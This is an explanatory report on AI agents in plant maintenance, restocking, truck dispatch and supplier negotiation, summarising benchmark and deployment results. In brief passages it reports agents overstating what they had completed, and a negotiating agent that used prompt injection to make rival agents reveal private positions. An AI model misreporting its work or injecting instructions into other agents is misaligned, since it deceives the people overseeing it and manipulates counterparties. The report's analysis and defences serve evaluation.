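GPT-4.1 completed 65% of the tasks under a supervisor and 38% with a fixed plan. No model completed more than 46% with a fixed plan, although fixed plans usually took fewer steps. Work orders were especially hard for two smaller models, Granite 3.3 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, which solved 2 and 7 of the 36 work-order tasks, compared with 15 and 12 of the 20 sensor-data tasks. An agent's ability to retrieve readings is therefore weak evidence that it can plan a repair.

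A language model, Llama 4 Maverick, graded the answers against the experts' descriptions of a good response. Patel and colleagues chose it after having four experts grade 40 tasks, because its grades matched the experts' more closely than those of GPT-4.1, which matched 69% of the time. The scores are therefore approximate, but the 27-point gap between the two designs is too large to dismiss as grading error.

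The team also searched 881 recorded runs under the supervisor for types of failure and found 122 cases in which an agent overstated what it had completed and 160 in which it recovered poorly from an error. If the maintenance agent wrongly reports that it has booked a crew for P-417, the planner may not find out until day 20. A fixed rule can catch this by checking the maintenance database, rather than the agent's report, for a crew, a reserved bearing and a permit request.

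In about 10% of cases, the agents failed to ask for clarification. When the team let the specialist agents ask the supervising agent questions, Llama 4 Maverick's completion rate rose from 59% to 66%. No person answered these questions, so the improvement came from information the system already had. The gain is about ten tasks, and Llama 4 Maverick was also the judge, so the true effect could be smaller.

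### Results from 2026

These were models from 2024 and 2025. *PHMForge* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones on 99 tasks involving bearings, motors, gearboxes, engines and batteries, with the results scored by hand. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 80.8% and the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 64.6%. The tasks differ from those in AssetOpsBench, and most concern diagnosis and forecasting, so the rise from 65% to 81% doesn't measure progress on scheduling. Because there were only 99 tasks, Opus 4.6's true rate could be from about 72% to 87%.

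The agent depended heavily on its specialised maintenance tools, and its completion rate fell to 25% when the researchers removed them. With the tools, most failures came from making correct calls in the wrong order, such as booking a crew for day 10 and then finding that the bearing arrives on day 12. Success also fell from 84% to 43% when the agent moved from diagnosing bearings to diagnosing motors without further preparation. None of the tasks involved pumps, so the chemical plant would need to test the agent on its own equipment.

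Better organisation can also help without a newer model. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) summarises 14 studies that extend AssetOpsBench. In one, changes to the agent's planning, including a version that verifies its plan, raised the pass rate from 43.2% to 55.5%. In another, switching on a model's extended reasoning cut fabricated content from 12% to 5% but did not improve data retrieval or the order in which the model called the specialists. The 14 studies are unpublished, and several were student projects, so these figures are less reliable than the original benchmark's.

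Results from a competition based on AssetOpsBench suggest the same. Every team had to use the same Llama 3 70B model. In *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge*, Patel, Shyalika and colleagues (2026) report that the strongest entries for carrying out plans selected responses more carefully, cleaned up the output and provided fallbacks for failed steps, but had no new designs.

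The plant might still prefer a fixed plan for some work, because a planner can read all of it before anything happens. That is impossible when a supervisor agent chooses each step as it goes. One compromise is to let the supervisor investigate freely, since reading records changes nothing, but require a fixed, checked plan before any agent books a crew or reserves a part.

### Letting a database do the counting

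Some of the agents' mistakes come from using a language model for tasks better suited to a database. To find out how often P-417 has needed a new bearing, an agent may have to read dozens of work orders and count the relevant ones. It can miss one or count another twice.

In *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations*, Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026) moved the AssetOpsBench data into a knowledge graph, a database that stores things and the links between them. A pump's entry, for example, would link to its sensors, its possible failures and its past repairs. The language model only translates the question into a database query, and the database does the counting and joining. They report that GPT-4's pass rate on 139 of the tasks rose from 65% to 82%. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 reached 83%.

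Much of that gain may come from a change in scoring. The 65% was scored with the benchmark's own rubric, and the 82% with a different scoring program. When Mandarapu and Kunkunuru applied the benchmark's rubric to GPT-4.1's answers, the model scored 0.71 for task completion, compared with the published 0.65, but the two scores came from different judge models. The results come from a single run, and the two researchers built the graph with their own company's database.

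With the graph, GPT-4o passed 32 of 36 work-order tasks but only 8 of 20 tasks that needed several specialists. Twelve of those 20 required forecasts or anomaly detection, which no database query can provide.

The graph was also of little use until the model had an accurate description of it. The first version passed 55% of the tasks, fewer than the original system, which had no graph. Its instructions listed the wrong field names, and correcting them raised the score on failure-type tasks from 30% to 93%. The researchers refined the instructions over three rounds on the same 139 tasks, so the final score is probably higher than the system would get on new questions.

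Even so, a plant can safely use a database for exact counts, whatever the size of the gain. The counts will be only as accurate as the maintenance records.

### Automatic work orders in use

*From Automation to Autonomy* (Bradley, Athawale and Sampathkumaran, 2026), from the chip maker Intel, describes one of the more detailed deployments. Software combines several anomaly measures into a score from 0 to 100. A score above 70 leads to an investigation, one above 85 to an alert, and one above 95 can create a work order. An agent drafts the order with the predicted failure date, the recommended action and the parts, and a person must approve it. The software also accounts for crew availability, stock and the production schedule.

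Intel times its warnings to allow for delivery. If a material takes 14 days to arrive, the warning comes 21 days before the predicted failure. With the same one-week margin, a bearing that takes 12 days would need a warning 19 days ahead. Had the weather stayed cool, P-417 would have been expected to fail on day 30, so the warning would have come on day 11 and the bearing on day 23, three days after the stoppage. The plant should therefore count back from the last suitable stoppage before the predicted failure, not from the failure itself.

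Bradley and colleagues report that automatic work orders cut technicians' workload by 15% to 20%, but they give no baseline or method of measurement. They also report a saving of 120,000 working hours a year, equivalent to roughly 60 full-time jobs, though the summary says "more than" that number and the main text says "up to". The main text attributes those hours to an application that lets staff look up data and create work orders in one place. Intel rolled out its data-analysis tools widely in 2023 and 2024, and dates its use of agents from 2026. The hours saved are therefore mostly evidence for joining up databases.

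IBM's system is more cautious. It summarises the condition of each piece of equipment and recommends work, but takes no action itself. *Evidence-Driven Reasoning for Industrial Maintenance Using Heterogeneous Data* (O'Donncha, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes its use on about 1,500 pieces of equipment at 14 sites. The language model labels the equipment "normal", "needs attention" or "not enough data", and a separate set of fixed rules does the same. The two agreed in about 70% of cases, and in about 90% when the model's instructions spelled out the rules. The model still departed from the rules in the remaining 10% or so, which is a good reason to keep the separate check.

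The system produces a summary in 15 to 30 seconds, while the manual work takes 20 to 30 minutes per machine. For 1,000 pumps, that would be 4 to 8 hours of computing instead of 330 to 500 hours of work. But the manual times come from discussions with practitioners, and the comparison leaves out the time spent checking the summaries. At five minutes each, checking would add 83 hours, which would reduce the saving but still leave it large.

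Both accounts come from companies describing their own systems, and IBM also sells maintenance software. IBM staff led AssetOpsBench too, but its results are unflattering to the agents, which makes them more believable as a warning. *Toward Autonomous LLM-Based AI Agents for Predictive Maintenance* (2025), an academic review from the Polytechnic University of Turin, concludes that agents can soon help find information and support decisions, but that greater autonomy requires better benchmarks and more evidence of safety.

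That supports letting an agent draft the work order for P-417 and having the planner sign it. To find out whether the drafts save time, the plant could have the agent draft a random half of its work orders for three months, with planners writing the rest. It could then compare the two groups on how long planners spend on each order, including corrections, and how often a crew arrives to find a part or permit missing.

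## Ordering, stocking and shipping goods

The repair of P-417 on day 20 is possible only because the supplier can deliver a bearing in 12 days. A plant that uses the same bearing in many pumps would normally keep a few in stock and let software reorder them. Plants have used simple formulas for reordering for decades, and a language-model agent is worth using only if it does better.

### A rule for restocking

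An order-up-to rule starts from the inventory position:

stock in hand + goods on order − backlog.

The backlog is what customers (here, the plant's own fitters) have requested but not yet received. The software orders enough to raise the inventory position to a target, or nothing if the position is already that high.

Suppose the plant uses four bearings a week, orders at the end of each week and receives each order two weeks later, in time for that week's repairs. A target of 16 covers the next two weeks' use of eight bearings and leaves a safety stock of eight. Weekly use then doubles to eight from week 1 onwards. The table compares this rule with a version that ignores goods on order and has a target of 12, so that both begin by ordering four.

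| Week | Bearings used | Counting goods on order: stock left | Order | Ignoring goods on order: stock left | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 1 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 12 |
| 3 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 12 |
| 4 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| 5 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| 6 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| 7 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 12 |

If the software counts goods on order, its orders rise from 4 to 8 bearings and stay there, but if it ignores them, its orders swing between 4 and 12 forever, even though use never changes again. In the second case, the shelf is empty in week 2 and 8 bearings are on their way, but the software still orders 12, and another 12 a week later. When these arrive in weeks 4 and 5, the shelf fills up, orders drop to 4, and another shortage follows.

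A planner who keeps seeing an empty shelf will probably raise the target, which can make orders swing even if the software counts everything. Suppose the target is always four weeks of the latest use. In week 1, use doubles from 4 bearings a week to 8, so the target rises from 16 to 32. The position is only 8, so the plant orders 24 bearings, then 8 a week after that. If the supplier started with the same stock and follows the same rule, the order for 24 raises its target to 96, and it orders 104 from its own supplier. It then orders nothing for eight weeks.

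This increase in order swings along the supply chain, from customer to supplier, is called the bullwhip effect. Averaging the forecast reduces it. If the latest week counts for only 20% of the forecast, the plant's first order is about 11 bearings instead of 24. Other well-known causes are ordering in large batches, price changes, and customers who exaggerate their orders when a supplier rations goods.

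### One faulty model, hundreds of bearings

Maintenance software can create a much bigger jump in demand. Suppose an update makes the warning model flag 300 healthy pumps in one week, and each warning reserves a bearing. If the plant aims to stock four times the latest week's use, it would order 1,484 bearings, although it has only 1,000 pumps. The supplier doesn't know that the warnings are false alarms, so it may place an even larger order with the factory.

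The plant can prevent most of this by reserving a bearing only after a fitter has confirmed the fault. It should also keep such repairs out of the forecast, because the work orders already list how many bearings it needs and when. The purchasing system could also hold any order above three times the usual weekly amount until a planner has reviewed it. If the demand is real, for example because a whole batch of bearings is defective, the hold delays the order by a few hours.

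### Language models in the beer game

Much of the evidence on letting language models place orders comes from the beer game, a simulated supply chain with a retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which an order takes a week to reach the supplier and a delivery takes two more. Each case of beer costs 0.50 a week in storage and 1.00 a week if it is owed to a customer. Only the retailer sees customer demand, which is four cases a week at first and eight from the fifth week on.

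A separate copy of a language model ran each company. Long and colleagues compared the results with those of student teams at Georgia Tech, who had played under the same conditions. In games of 20 weeks, the students' costs averaged 3,207, while those of the best set of agents averaged 652, or 80% less. (The paper identifies the model as Qwen-3 4B in the text but as Qwen2.5 3B Instruct in the results table.) To help them, these agents were shown current customer demand and given a budget that limited their orders.

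The students' average is a poor guide to how a typical team played, because a few teams did very badly. The median team's cost was 1,735. GPT-5 mini averaged 2,142 without help, 33% less than the average team, but seven of the 11 teams beat it. Long and colleagues had already left out a twelfth team, whose cost was 208,920. The 80% result is more robust, since even the best student team, at 696, did slightly worse than the best agents' average.

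Among older models, agents using GPT-4o mini ran up more than twice the costs of the average student team, and two other models broke basic ordering rules in over a quarter of cases.

### The same demand, very different orders

Long and colleagues then ran a 25-week version 30 times with identical customer demand and instructions. GPT-5 mini's cost averaged 3,927, but its worst run cost 8,644. The last column below gives the standard deviation as a share of the average.

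| Agents | Average cost | Worst of 30 runs | Variation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B with a budget limit | about 1,240 | about 1,570 | 12% |
| Qwen-3 4B after joint training | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

The differences between runs grew from the retailer to the factory, and usually from week to week as well. Long and colleagues call this agent bullwhip. For stage *k* of the chain in week *t*, they measure it with the ratio

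Ψ*ₖ*(*t*) = Var(orders of stage *k* in week *t*) ÷ Var(orders of stage *k* − 1 in week *t*),

where both variances are taken across the repeated runs. Suppose that in three runs the retailer orders 7, 8 and 9 cases in week 15, and the wholesaler orders 4, 8 and 12. The variances are 1 and 16, so the ratio is 16. Any value above 1 means that the disagreement between runs has grown on its way up the chain. The ordinary bullwhip effect concerns how much a company's orders change from week to week within a single run, so a chain can have either problem without the other.

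The team also held customer demand at four cases a week throughout to rule it out as the cause. The orders still differed widely between runs.

A simplified mathematical model in the same paper helps to explain how small differences become large ones. Each company sets its target at θ times its forecast of weekly demand, and the forecast gives the latest week a weight of λ. Each stage then multiplies the variance it receives by at least

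Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ²/(2 − λ).

Γ is 2.6 for a target of three weeks' demand and a weight of 0.2. Each of the four stages also adds variation of its own, and if they all add the same amount, the variance of the factory's orders is at least 28 times that of the retailer's. A slight inconsistency in the retailer's agent may therefore cause serious trouble for the factory without the retailer ever noticing a problem.

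### Voting, budgets, training and shared data

Long and colleagues tried to reduce random variation in the model's orders by asking each ordering question 10 or 100 times and using the most common answer, but the orders varied about as much as before. They conclude that the model has no stable ordering policy, and that extra answers merely repeat errors such as overreacting to a backlog or neglecting goods already on order.

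That cannot fully explain this, because if the model repeated exactly the same error, every run would be the same. Voting also fails when the model is evenly split. If half its answers are 8 and half are 12, a vote over 100 answers can go either way, and the chain then amplifies the difference.

A budget limit worked much better. It capped each agent's total spending at twice total customer demand, which stopped agents from placing huge orders when they ran short. In the 25-week game, the limit cut Qwen-3 4B's average cost by 22% and its worst result by 45%. In the 20-week game, it saved 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick. The researchers could set a suitable limit because they knew total demand in advance, but a plant has to estimate it. A limit based on last year's use might stop the plant from ordering the bearings it needs in an unusually bad year.

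Further training brought the lowest costs. The model played batches of simulated games with random demand, and the training made it more likely to repeat the orders from the cheaper games. One model learned from the experience of all four companies and then ran each of them separately. When the team instead trained a separate model for each company on that company's own costs, the chain performed worse than with no training. Both versions judged orders by the later costs of the company that placed them, so the pooled experience probably made the difference. In a real chain, companies that compete or bargain with one another would have to agree to pool their experience.

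Sharing data during the game had mixed effects. When all four agents were given current customer demand, costs fell by 18% for GPT-5 mini and 7% for Qwen-3 4B. Adding five weeks of demand history and an analysis of its volatility helped the older GPT-4o mini, but the more advanced models did worse than with current demand alone. Sharing stock levels and goods on order often increased the bullwhip effect. Long and colleagues suggest that the extra information distracts the models, but did not test this. An order-up-to rule needs the figure for goods on order and always uses it in the same way, whereas a language model may weight it differently each time.

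The wording of the instructions also affected costs. Asking the agents to minimise the weighted average of backlog and storage costs, instead of total costs, cut GPT-4o mini's costs by 44%. The same change raised GPT-5 mini's costs by 22% in the results table, although Long and colleagues describe the effect on advanced models as negligible. A plant should therefore repeat its tests whenever someone edits the instructions.

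### A second test, and the order nobody placed

*MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026) found even larger differences between runs in a similar game with newer models. Amar divided the variance of each company's orders by the variance of customer demand. For the supplier at the top of a chain run by GPT-6 Luna, this ratio was 8 in one run and 134 in the next, with the same demand and the same simulated factory fire. Three demand patterns of 12 periods each are too few to rank the models, but the results confirm that one good run is weak evidence of how well a model performs.

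Much of the swing came from ordering in batches. GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ordered nothing in 39% to 60% of their decisions and then placed large orders, although the game had no fixed charge per order to make this worthwhile.

Amar's order-up-to rule, which kept updating its forecast, was also unstable, and by the top of the chain its orders varied 41 times as much as customer demand. A rule that passed on each order it received caused almost no amplification except during the fire. A plant that replaces an unstable agent with a formula therefore still has to check how quickly the formula's target changes.

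Some of the apparent decisions to order nothing were software failures. In the first round, 22 of DeepSeek's 288 calls failed because the answer exceeded the permitted length, and the game recorded each failure as an order of zero. At the chemical plant, the same fault would leave the store without bearings, while the log would show a decision not to buy any. The purchasing system should record "no answer" separately from "order nothing", and use the ordinary formula until the agent responds again.

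### When the warning may be wrong

Language models might have an advantage over formulas when warnings are written in words, because a formula can take a probability as input but not a weather bulletin. Joo, Cheon and Lee (2026), in *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*, tested this in a beer game with a port between an overseas factory and an importer. On day 11, all four companies receive a warning that a typhoon has a 50% chance of closing the port. On day 15, an update raises the chance to 70% or lowers it to 30%. Any closure lasts from day 17 to day 19. The importer's orders take four days to arrive, so only those placed by day 12 arrive before a closure.

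The baseline was an order-up-to rule with fixed targets. Customers buy four units a day on average, so the importer needs 16 units for the four days until an order arrives, plus a safety stock of four. A three-day closure costs the importer 12 units of supply, so the expected loss at a 50% chance of closure is six units. In simulations with 1,000 demand patterns, raising the importer's target by half the expected loss worked best, but it saved only 6 cost units per run, or about 1%. Raising the target by four times the expected loss increased costs by 111 units. When all four companies stocked up, the warning never saved money, because the wholesaler and retailer drained the importer's stock before the port closed.

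The agents played ten of these demand patterns. The table shows the extra orders for the whole chain when, according to the update, the storm is heading for the port.

| Who places the orders | Cost in normal weather, compared with the rule | Extra units ordered after the warning | Change in expected cost due to the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order-up-to rule, best response | – | 7 | −8 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | +4% | 13 | +17 |
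| GPT-6.2 Sol | +16% | 26 | +26 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +44% | 47 | +62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +77% | 33 | +169 |

The warning raised costs on all ten patterns for Opus and Sonnet. The increases for Terra and Sol could be due to chance. Depending on the model, 44% to 90% of the loss came from cases where the port stayed open. A plant that tests its ordering agent only on real emergencies would miss that part of the loss.

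Sonnet lost the most, although it ordered less extra stock than Opus. It placed only 27% of its extra orders in time and kept ordering while the port was closed. At the importer, it gave goods already on order only 27% of the weight it gave stock in hand, and at the wholesaler only 13%. Terra's figures ranged from 69% to 90%. The finding that people neglect goods on order comes from John Sterman's 1989 experiment, in which the figure for human players was 34%.

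All four models ran with little reasoning, one wording of the instructions and only ten demand patterns, so the ranking might change with other settings. The results still suggest that it is safer to have a language model read the bulletin and fill in the probability and length of a closure, and to have a formula calculate the order. At the chemical plant, an email about a strike at the bearing factory would then change one delivery time, which a planner can check quickly.

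### How far the game carries

Long and colleagues treat agents' wins over student teams in the beer game as evidence that language models can manage a supply chain at the level of human experts. They cite earlier research in which students and experienced managers played the game about equally well. But managers at work seldom order by intuition, as the game requires. They usually have software that already counts goods on order, and the agents would have to beat that software.

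In normal weather, Joo and colleagues' four agents had costs 18% to 52% lower than a rule that imitates human players, but all four had higher costs than the order-up-to rule. A company that already uses an order-up-to rule should therefore not expect savings near 80%.

The game is also unusually famous. Long and colleagues told the model that it was playing the Beer Distribution Game and tested it with the standard rise in demand from four to eight. The models may have read about that rise, and about the mistake of ignoring goods on order, during training. Joo and colleagues left out the game's name for this reason.

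The agents could perform better or worse in a real supply chain than in the game, which has one product and one supplier at each stage, with fixed delivery times. A bearing manufacturer serves thousands of plants, and swings in their orders partly cancel out unless the same event affects them all. The manufacturer may also ration goods or change its prices, which gives customers new reasons to order too much. Long and colleagues cite evidence that the bullwhip effect varies in size between industries.

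The game is better evidence of an agent's weaknesses than of its readiness for real use. If an agent orders very differently in identical games with one product, a company has good reason to limit what the agent can buy. An agent that does well in the game still has to be tested on the company's own products and suppliers.

### Replenishment systems in use

The largest well-documented system keeps the order-up-to rule and uses software to learn the target. *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes how Alibaba uses the system for the products it sells itself on its Tmall shopping site. A neural network sets a target for each product in each warehouse, based on data such as past sales, forecasts, coming promotions and delivery times. The software then subtracts the stock in hand and on order, and buys the difference. Since October 2025, the system has covered more than a million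 product-warehouse combinations.

The engineers trained the network by reinforcement learning on replayed sales histories. Without the inventory formula and a related adjustment for each product's sales volume, the same learning method performed worse in tests on later sales data. Its share of days out of stock was 10 percentage points higher, and it held each item about six days longer.

When Alibaba extended the system to most of its products in April 2025, it compared the results with a simulation of what its earlier software would have done. Imported goods spent one day less in stock on average and domestic goods two days less, with no distinguishable change in how often products ran out. Alibaba estimates that this reduced its stock by 350 million yuan, or 7%, and saves 13.3 million yuan a year in financing costs. An earlier pilot had cut the time in stock by 9.5 days, but Alibaba had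 chosen products with unusually bad inventory problems for that pilot, so there was more room for improvement.

Staff set the goals for service and stock turnover, and the system converts these into the rewards used in training. Xie and colleagues do not describe anyone approving individual orders, and a person could check only a small fraction of the more than one million combinations.

The Chinese retailer JD.com tested a different system on 331 snack products for 30 days in September 2025. According to *ORPR* (2025), these products spent 5.3 days less in stock than similar products under the old software, and were available 2.3% more of the time. After allowing for differences between the two groups a year earlier, the gains were 4.1 days and 0.5%. Staff can still reject or change the software's orders. For the test, managers favoured products with a high "automation rate", the share of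 the software's decisions that staff adopt. The test therefore provides little evidence about products for which buyers often overrule the software, perhaps because they have information it lacks.

Buyers' knowledge helped before big sales events. In simulations of one promotion, the new system ordered too cautiously because it had been trained mostly on ordinary weeks. After further training on a small set of experts' decisions, its saving over the old software rose from 9.9% to 11.2%.

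JD.com gives language models a smaller role. Qi, Yin and colleagues (2025) report in *Leveraging LLM-Based Agents for Intelligent Supply Chain Planning* that the models retrieve data, write analysis code and draft sales and stock plans when a planner asks. The time spent on weekly data processing and analysis fell by about 40%, and the rate at which stock met demand rose by 2% to 3%. These are before-and-after figures without a comparison group, so a calmer season or better forecasts could explain part of the improvement in stock.

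All these systems come from online retail, where a product may sell hundreds of times a week and mistakes soon show up in the sales figures. A plant may use a particular bearing only twice a year, which leaves far less data to learn from, and a shortage could stop a pump. For such parts, a fixed stock target based on delivery time and the cost of a breakdown is easier to justify. But the retailers' caution about what to automate applies more widely. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) finds that companies generally confine reinforcement learning to a narrow component and keep the existing controller or optimiser around it, much as Alibaba kept its inventory formula.

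### Sending out the trucks

Once the supplier has packed the bearing, a person or software must decide which truck takes it and when. A dispatcher matches vehicles to routes, allowing for drivers' hours, delivery windows, load limits and, for electric trucks, range. *Current Practices in Electricy Demand and Charging Scheduling* (2026) describes two overlapping kinds of software used for this work. Transport management software usually combines pallets and packages into full loads, and fleet management software plans the vehicles that carry them. Either may include an optimiser that assigns loads to routes.

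Deciding when a truck should leave involves a trade-off similar to the one in restocking. Waiting for more parcels lowers the cost per parcel but delays delivery. *Tuning Dispatch Thresholds for Fixed Last-Mile Routes* (2026) examined a rule that a delivery company already uses, in which a truck leaves once it has a base number of parcels plus an additional number based on the route's length. For example, with a base of 100 parcels and two more per kilometre, a truck on a 20 km route would leave once it had 140.

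The researchers replayed a month of real parcel traffic with many settings of the rule. The company was using two versions, and no other setting tested was both cheaper and faster than the first. The second had too high a base and too small an addition for distance, so trucks on short routes waited too long and trucks on long routes left too empty. The company could correct this by changing two numbers, without any new AI. However, the gains come from a simulation, and actual drivers and customers might respond differently to new departure times.

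A fixed threshold needs no approval for each truck, but someone has to choose the two numbers and review them when traffic changes. Where each trip is different, a dispatcher may want to see the plan first. *Operator-in-the-Loop Rolling Dispatch for Damage-Assessment Crews Under Partial Storm Information* (2025) proposes software that recommends a sequence of jobs for each crew inspecting storm damage, which the operator can accept, change or reject. After approval, the system freezes the crew's first job so that later recalculations don't send people back and forth. The same freeze would suit an urgent delivery, such as the bearing for P-417, because a truck that has already left should not be turned around just to make another parcel's route slightly cheaper.

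## Buying and negotiating between companies' machines

A stock formula or a work order determines how many bearings to buy, but the purchasing software still has to find a seller and agree on a price and a delivery date. Suppose three suppliers' systems accept enquiries from other companies' programs. On day 0 the plant's software sends each of them the same call for offers for one bearing of the type in P-417, to be delivered by day 19, with replies due by noon on day 1. Each supplier's system checks its stock, calculates a price and replies.

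If a bearing arrives too late for the stoppage on day 20, P-417 will break down, which costs €13,000 more than the planned repair. The software therefore adds the expected cost of lateness to each price.

| Supplier | Price | Promised delivery | Chance of missing day 20 | Price plus expected cost of lateness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | €180 | Day 12 | 2% | €440 |
| B | €150 | Day 22 | 100% | €13,150 |
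| C | €240 | Day 6 | 0.5% | €305 |

Supplier C wins even though its price is the highest. The software accepts its offer, rejects the other two and waits for C's system to confirm the order. The plant has to take the percentages from its own delivery records, because a supplier that can win by promising speed has a reason to overstate how fast it can deliver.

### Bidding by fixed messages

This sequence is older than the industrial internet. Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, designed it for networks of computers that share out work, such as sensors tracking vehicles across a region. The computer with a task, called the manager, sends an announcement specifying who may bid, what the task is, what a bid must contain, and the deadline. Idle computers rank the announcements and bid on the one that suits them best. The manager ranks the bids and awards the task, and can do so before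 the deadline if a good enough bid arrives.

If nobody bids, the manager can demand an immediate answer, and the other computers reply that they are busy, are ineligible or rank other tasks higher. A manager buying a bearing would ask again later if the suppliers were busy, and might accept another manufacturer's equivalent part if they were ineligible. If the manager already knows which computer should get the task, it can skip the bidding and award the task directly, much as a plant orders under an annual contract.

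Smith's computers all worked on the same problem and had no reason to mislead one another, but companies may have reason to do so. VDI/VDE's *Language for I4.0 components* (2020), part 2 of the German standard VDI/VDE 2193, adapts the protocol to equipment with different owners and is intended to produce legally binding agreements between them. It defines one procedure with a single round of offers and another with repeated rounds.

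Universität Magdeburg's *Specification Testbed "AAS networked"* (2019) shows how the single round works. The provider's software checks whether it recognizes the requested service, then whether it can meet the technical requirements, and only then calculates a price and a time. It can answer with a proposal, a refusal or "not understood", or send no reply. The requester accepts one proposal and rejects the rest. The last message confirms that the provider has done the work, so a plant buying a bearing this way also needs an earlier confirmation that the supplier has booked the order.

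Every message has a type and its own number, and can specify which message it answers, so an acceptance can refer to one particular offer. A message can also set a deadline for the reply. The standard does not cover how each side decides. C's system will correctly interpret the plant's request for delivery by day 19, but the plant has to work out whether getting C's bearing six days sooner than A's is worth €60.

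Binding offers slow the procedure down when many machines use it at once. Dietrich, Lechler and Verl (2026) simulated up to 512 requesters and 256 providers in *Analysis of Asset Administration Shell-based Negotiation Processes for Scaling Applications*. A provider could keep only one offer open at a time, and requesters waited five seconds for offers before taking the cheapest. Each provider had about two 20-second jobs, so the round could have finished in roughly a minute, but it took up to six. Starting so many programs caused some of the delay, but requesters also had to repeat their calls, about four times each in the larger runs, because the providers they needed were unavailable. Smith described this trade-off in 1980. A computer that makes several binding bids may win more work than it can do promptly, while one that makes a single bid sits idle until it gets an answer.

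If the programs for 1,000 pumps each requested offers for a single bearing, suppliers would tie up stock in offers that would mostly never be accepted. A single request for the week's total avoids this. The problem is still mostly theoretical, because machines that start such negotiations themselves are a subject of research, according to Dietrich and colleagues, who found no standard software for them.

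### Negotiating in free text

Fixed messages can carry only the terms their designers foresaw. In free text, a supplier could offer a reconditioned bearing, split a delivery, or cut the price in return for a year's orders. But a language model then has to decide whether "we can probably do day 10" is a binding offer.

The largest test of such negotiations was a competition reported in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025). In it, 253 people wrote instructions for agents, which then met in about 120,000 negotiations over a chair, a tenancy and a job. All the agents ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini. Agents instructed to be warm reached agreement more often but got less from each deal, while dominant agents got more. If the same holds for bearings, a warm agent suits a plant with only one supplier that can deliver in time, because failing to agree would cost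 the plant €13,000. A plant with several suitable suppliers can risk pressing harder.

By July 2026 the project had run more than 180,000 negotiations, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026). The overall winner reasoned through its preparation before each of nearly 400 negotiations. Another successful agent used prompt injection to make opponents reveal their private positions. The plant can guard against this by not telling its agent the highest price it would pay or the day on which P-417 is likely to fail. The purchasing system can hold those figures and return only "allowed" or "not allowed" for each proposed deal. An opponent could still learn something about the limit from a series of refusals, so the system should also cap the number of attempts.

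### Walmart's chatbot and its successors

The best-known commercial system, a chatbot that Walmart uses from the company Pactum, has much less freedom. It negotiates with suppliers too small to be worth a buyer's time, and a person usually answers for the supplier. Walmart's managers choose the suppliers and define acceptable trade-offs, such as a discount in return for earlier payment, and the chatbot can offer only these. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation*, the outcomes are deterministic, which removes the risk of a surprising deal.

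In a Canadian pilot of a negotiating chatbot, covering items such as carts and fleet services, Walmart hoped to reach agreement with 20% of the participating suppliers and reached it with 64%. *AI Powers Procurement at Walmart*, from the American supply-chain association ASCM, puts the savings at 1.5% and the average time to agreement at 11 days. After Walmart extended the system to other countries, the agreement rate rose to 68% and the savings to 3%. According to Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors*, Pactum said the chatbot had negotiated with 2,000 suppliers at once, and about three-quarters of suppliers preferred it to a human negotiator.

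MIT Sloan Management Review later reported average savings of 7% to 10%. These figures probably cover different contracts, and none comes from a comparison with similar suppliers that Walmart did not approach. The agreement rates also exclude suppliers that declined to take part. Paying early can offset part of a discount. If a buyer borrows at 6% a year and pays 30 days earlier to get a 2% discount, it spends about 0.5% on interest and saves about 1.5%. Even a small saving may still be worthwhile, because Walmart had not previously negotiated with many of these suppliers.

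By 2025 the chatbot was closing some deals for frequently bought, low-margin goods without human approval. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (Revilla and Saenz, 2025) reports that an expert at the shipping company Maersk still approved the final agreement. Vodafone used a similar arrangement for maintenance and operations contracts, with people making the critical decisions.

Vendors now aim at larger purchases. Vertice (2026) launched an agent for buying software. The company says that by its launch the agent had handled $500 million of spending in more than 4,000 negotiations, or around $125,000 each. The start-up Lio has people confirm every round of negotiation at first. Its chief executive says customers then raise the amount the agent may negotiate alone from thousands of dollars to tens or hundreds of thousands (interview reported by 鲍, *a16z对话：企业级软件都将被AI Agent重做一遍*).

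For the largest contracts, Lio's software only advises. Its chief executive gives the example of a supplier that asks for 10% more because oil prices have risen by 10%. The software shows that oil-based materials make up just 30% of the part's cost, which would justify a rise of 3%, although he put it at about 4%. A plant could use a fixed formula to check every price increase this way.

### Agents that bought, sold and ran a shop

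Walmart's chatbot chooses among approved terms. Researchers have also tested agents that search for sellers and decide for themselves what to buy. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market at Microsoft in which up to 100 customers' agents dealt with 300 businesses' agents, either restaurants or building contractors. They scored each purchase as

value × fit − price,

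where fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any. Suppose the right bearing is worth €400 to the plant. Buying it for €240 scores 160, and buying one of the wrong size for €150 scores −150.

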